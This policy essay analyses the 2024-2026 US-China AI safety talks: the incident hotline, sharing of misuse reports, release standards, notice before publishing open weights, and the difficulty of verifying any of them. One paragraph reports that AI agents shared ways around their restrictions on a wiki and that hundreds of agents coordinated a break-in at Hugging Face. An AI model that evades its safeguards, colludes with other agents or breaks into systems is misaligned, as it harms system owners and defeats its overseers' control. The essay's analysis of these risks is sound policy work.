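American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and neither side announced a result. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but officials held no second meeting on AI.

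The two governments returned to the subject when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. The protocol would have been a joint access restriction, but the two sides signed nothing in May, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In August, China complained about Mythos and about its own exclusion.

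The next talks took place on 20 September in New York, during a round of trade negotiations. The Americans had said beforehand that they wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents threatening national security. China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (Qin, 2026).

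Beijing accepted the idea of an alert system within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced both in almost the same words, but called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

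On the day he met Xi, Trump said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But after their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Neither government has published a text or explained how it would enforce the commitment.

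The Shenzhen understanding doesn't limit who may have a model that can hack, and it may not affect much state hacking either. Stealing documents from a foreign ministry is espionage, and either government could argue that it involves no military decision. The meaning of "involved" is also unclear when an AI agent can work through a network for 15 hours. An officer who starts the agent and reads its report the next day might count as involved.

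It is also unclear whether officials held a separate AI session in November, as planned, or treated the Shenzhen meeting as that session. Trade talks have moved faster. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

### Where the common interest ends

Both countries have good reason to keep hacking tools from criminals. In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the New York arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, disrupted trading in US government debt, so both governments would have gained from stopping the attackers. Unofficial talks between experts from the two countries have also found common ground. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in one such dialogue, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks.

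The two governments share an interest in keeping AI cyber tools from criminals and terrorists, but not in restricting their own hackers. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. A month earlier, China had accused the NSA of breaking into China's national timekeeping centre. Neither government is likely to give up a tool that it believes the other is using.

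Bessent's protocol avoided this problem by covering only non-state actors, but private contractors that work for governments are hard to classify. Documents leaked in 2024 from I-Soon, a private Chinese security company, described hacking it had done for police and intelligence customers. American agencies also buy exploits from private firms. If contractors count as non-state actors, both governments would have to cut off some of their own suppliers, but exempting contractors would let either government protect a criminal group by calling it one.

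This helps explain China's complaint about being excluded. From Beijing's perspective, Anthropic withheld Mythos from Chinese banks and hospitals while an American spy agency used it. Chinese companies also could not use Mythos to check software written in China.

### Obstacles to a joint restriction

The US and Chinese governments have not agreed on what makes a model dangerous. If they restricted any model that solves a particular cyber range in at least half of its attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% would still reach that mark by luck in about 37% of ten-attempt tests. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 3%. The median cost of a run for GPT-6.2 Astra on the AI Security Institute's hardest range is $168. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, which governments could easily afford.

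Choosing the test is harder. Scores depend on which tools a model gets, how long it is allowed to work and whether testers switch off its safeguards. The official US test is classified, and the United States could hardly ask China to respect a threshold that it will not describe.

An agreement on AI models would be harder to verify than a nuclear agreement, where each side can count the other's missile silos from space. A model is a file, and the weights of GLM-5.3 would fit on many laptops, so an inspector who found no copy in one building would learn almost nothing. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show which model it is running.

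Checking who uses a model would be even more intrusive. Inspectors would need to read the host's records, which may describe flaws that customers have not yet fixed, and a spy agency's records would show its targets. Each country could test the other's public services as an ordinary customer, but this would reveal nothing about a model that a laboratory shared only with its own government.

A rule against publishing the weights of highly capable models would hurt China far more than the United States, because publishing is how many Chinese developers win users abroad. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models, American models had 76% of use in September 2025. A year later, Chinese models were handling about three times as much text as American ones, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, so these figures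 probably overstate China's share of the whole market, but they still show what its developers could lose. The Chinese government also has a diplomatic interest in open models. It was courting other countries with open-source AI during the September talks, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept export controls on chips out of the September talks. Excluding them made it easier to agree on an alert channel but removed the most obvious thing the United States could offer in return for limits on open models. The US tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a China Economic Net commentary republished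 by Qianlong, supports the dialogue but says technology and trade barriers only raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation.

The American argument for keeping chip controls separate from limits on models is that chips help China's armed forces as well as its companies, so relaxing the controls could harm security more than a Chinese promise about models would improve it. This is a serious objection to trading one for the other, but it leaves the United States asking China to restrict its models, which are its best AI export, while still limiting China's supply of chips.

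The two governments also fear different things. American officials put AI-directed cyberattacks on the agenda, while Xi spoke in Shenzhen of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. In September, after renewed warnings in the US that AI could kill everyone, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the debate there as "fear-mongering". Some people in China also saw the calls for an AI slowdown, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, as an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

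An agreement aimed only at criminals would have missed two incidents this year involving OpenAI's own agents, which Imran Khalid describes in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). In one, the agents posted about 18,000 messages on a disused German wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions. In the other, nearly 700 agents coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in either incident.

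In a military example described by Huxiu, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot this spring to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN revealed the episode two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu suggests that it led to the alert channel. The episode may have added urgency, but it can't explain why the talks took place, because Reuters had already reported them on 7 September.

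### Four measures that need no inspection

The two countries could still agree on measures that don't require either to open its laboratories:

| Measure | What it would need | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Offices on duty at all hours, a list of incidents to report and regular test calls | An attack or accident comes to light and the other side had sent no warning |
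| Shared misuse reports | Developers willing to report, and a way to remove customers' data and intelligence sources | Usually it wouldn't, unless the other side had its own evidence about the same attackers |
| Parallel release standards | Common tests and minimum safeguards, which each government enforces at home | Outsiders test a released model and find that it falls short |
| Notice before publishing weights | An agreed class of models, a notice period and a contact in each country | The weights appear without notice |

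The **hotline** is the only measure the governments have accepted so far. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese port's computers without the company intending it, the port would see an intrusion from American servers, and Beijing might assume it was an attack. If the company discovered the break-in, a call within the hour would help the port shut the agent out and give Beijing another explanation. But a government could also use the line to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the warning would need technical details that the port could check.

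By mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious, and that China wants neither country to define a serious threat alone. The Treasury and trade officials who negotiated the channel are the wrong people to run it because they don't monitor networks, so an alert would have to reach a cybersecurity agency quickly.

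A hotline between the two governments is useful only if both answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Test calls and minor alerts would be an easy way to build that habit.

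Sharing **misuse reports** could help AI companies identify criminals who move between models. If Anthropic bans a ransomware gang, the gang can switch to a Chinese service the same day, but a warning from Anthropic might let that service recognise the gang. The Americans have raised the idea of asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

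However, a detailed report shows how the developer caught the attacker, which would help a rival avoid detection when it distils the developer's models. Huxiu reports that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September. The laboratories could start by sharing descriptions of attack methods without account data. These descriptions would be less useful for catching a particular gang, but they would reveal little more than the threat reports some companies already publish.

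Both sides have support for at least discussing release standards. Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

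Each country would enforce the standard under its own law, so neither would need to trust the other's inspectors. China could include its draft export controls on technology for generating malicious code in its version of the standard. The current US review is voluntary and secret and does not cover open-weight models, so the United States would first have to write a standard it could show to China. The standard would not affect models that a laboratory never releases.

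Notice before publication is the easiest promise to check. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run the tests, so these models are the easiest to verify, even though they are the hardest to control after release. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 has shown that a pause is practical. Chinese developers would need to announce only a publication date and some test results, and would not have to hand over the weights early.

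Two weeks is barely enough time to patch a serious flaw, so 30 days would be more useful. Most of the burden would still fall on China. The United States could offset this by giving the same notice before the general release of a hosted model, or by promising to report flaws that American models find in Chinese software. Defenders could use the notice period to install patches and prepare for more attacks, though notice would not stop publication.

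A 2015 agreement suggests what to expect from promises of this kind. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own businesses. The agreement included no inspections. It also did not restrict ordinary espionage, which probably made it easier to sign. The security firm FireEye recorded a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, although the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have helped for a while, and outsiders could notice when it failed because the victims and security companies had their own evidence.

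### Negotiating now or waiting

The main American argument for waiting is that the United States is ahead and should not accept limits that help China catch up. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A restriction that neither side can verify is more likely to help China, because an American company watched by courts and journalists would probably obey it, while a Chinese laboratory could break it in secret with its government's approval. Talks can also show a rival what American agencies can detect.

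Some in China also have a reason to wait. If they expect Chinese models to catch up with American ones within a year, an agreement now could keep China in second place. Each government can therefore believe that waiting will improve its relative position, though at least one of them must be wrong.

The argument for negotiating now starts with the American lead, which has been so short that restricting American companies alone can't protect American hospitals for long. China faces the same risk, because criminals can also use a downloaded Chinese model to attack Chinese hospitals. According to Chow, former American officials made a more self-interested argument in July, saying that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

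The Chinese government supports the talks in general terms. It called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries in November to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences (ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). Neither statement commits China to restricting any AI model.

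There is a fairly strong case for waiting before agreeing to a binding limit on models, because one side could secretly breach it and leave the side that complied worse off. The case for delaying a hotline or a notice period is weak, since neither would slow American research. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) similarly judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

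Even narrow cooperation on AI depends on the wider US–China relationship. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, a new tariff dispute could end it before anyone has tested the hotline.
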